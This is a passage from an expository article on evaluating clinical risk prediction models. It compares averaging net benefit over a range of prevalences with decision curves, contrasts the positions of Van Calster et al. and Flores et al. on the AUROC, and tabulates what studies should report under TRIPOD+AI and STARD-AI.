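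They propose choosing the range deliberately. A user fixes the relative harm of the two mistakes and sets a lower and an upper limit for the prevalence. The method then corrects the predicted risks for each prevalence in the range, reweights the patients as in the case-control example, and averages the net benefit. It gives equal weight to equal steps in log-odds, because prevalence can differ tenfold or more between populations. The average has an exact formula, a version of log loss that ignores differences between risks outside the relevant range. (Flores and colleagues reward true negatives instead of penalising false positives. This adds the same amount to every model's net benefit at a given prevalence, so the ranking stays the same.)

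At t = 10%, with both cut-offs held constant, the ordinary net benefit averages 0.041 for the learned model and 0.052 for the fixed score across prevalences from 2% to 20%. With constant cut-offs, net benefit changes linearly with prevalence, so these averages equal the net benefits at the average prevalence of 8.1%. Averaging is more informative when the cut-off moves with the corrected risks, because the result then depends on more of the ROC curve and on calibration.

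A score with a positive average net benefit can still do harm at one end of the prevalence range. The learned model's average is positive, but its net benefit at 2% prevalence is −0.009, so a clinic with that prevalence should not use it at this cut-off.

Flores and colleagues applied their method to predictions of death in a public sample of US intensive care records. The AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the predicted risks were badly calibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. At equal prevalences, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients. The method expresses the better ranking and the worse calibration in the same units, so readers can see which matters more. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to show that the same is true of the full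 database.

Van Calster et al. and Flores et al. both reject accuracy as a measure, want the harm of each mistake stated openly, and regard calibration as essential. They disagree about whether to keep the AUROC. Van Calster et al. defend it as a measure of discrimination alone, to be read beside the calibration plot and net benefit. Flores et al. object that an AUROC and a calibration error have different units, so nobody can tell whether a gain in one makes up for a loss in the other. Net benefit largely avoids this problem, because poor ranking and poor calibration near t both lower it.

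The two also differ in that a decision curve fixes the prevalence and varies t, while the average over prevalences fixes t and varies the prevalence. A clinic that knows its prevalence has little use for an average and should calculate net benefit at its own figure. A developer choosing one model for many hospitals has more reason to average, but should also plot net benefit against prevalence to show any range where using the model would be harmful. Averaging assumes a pure shift across the whole range of prevalences, which is less likely to be true when the range is wide.

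### What a report should state

Readers can recalculate most of these measures for their own clinic if a paper gives the right counts. Two current reporting guidelines cover much of the information they need. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist for studies of prediction models. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) does the same for studies of diagnostic tests that use AI, and *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* lists the items.

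| What to state | What it is for | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with and without the outcome, in each analysis | Calculating prevalence | TRIPOD+AI |
| Definition of the outcome and the time window | Checking that two studies measured the same thing | TRIPOD+AI |
| Two-by-two table at each cut-off | Calculating precision and net benefit at any prevalence | STARD-AI |
| Reason for each cut-off | Spotting cut-offs tuned on the test data | Both |
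| Any rebalancing and later recalibration | Finding the right training prevalence for the log-odds correction | TRIPOD+AI |
| Severity in ill patients and other diagnoses in the rest | Judging whether a shift could be pure | STARD-AI |
| Confidence intervals | Carrying uncertainty through a conversion | Both |

Authors should report four things that the guidelines don't always require. TRIPOD+AI requires the reason for a cut-off only when a study develops a model, so a study that only tests one could omit it. STARD-AI requires authors to report whether the dataset has the distribution of disease expected among the intended patients, but neither checklist requires them to recalculate their results if it doesn't. Neither explicitly requires the value of t, or whether the counts refer to patients, admissions or hourly predictions.

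To redraw a curve or recalibrate a model, readers need each patient's predicted risk and outcome, not just counts at one cut-off. Authors can sometimes publish these data even when they can't share medical records. Privacy rules prevented Van Calster and colleagues from releasing the full ADNEX dataset, but they published the estimated risk and outcome for all 894 women, along with their code. Anyone can use these data to recalculate all four recommended measures and, assuming a pure shift in prevalence, to estimate the net benefit at a hospital where far fewer than 49% of tumours are malignant.
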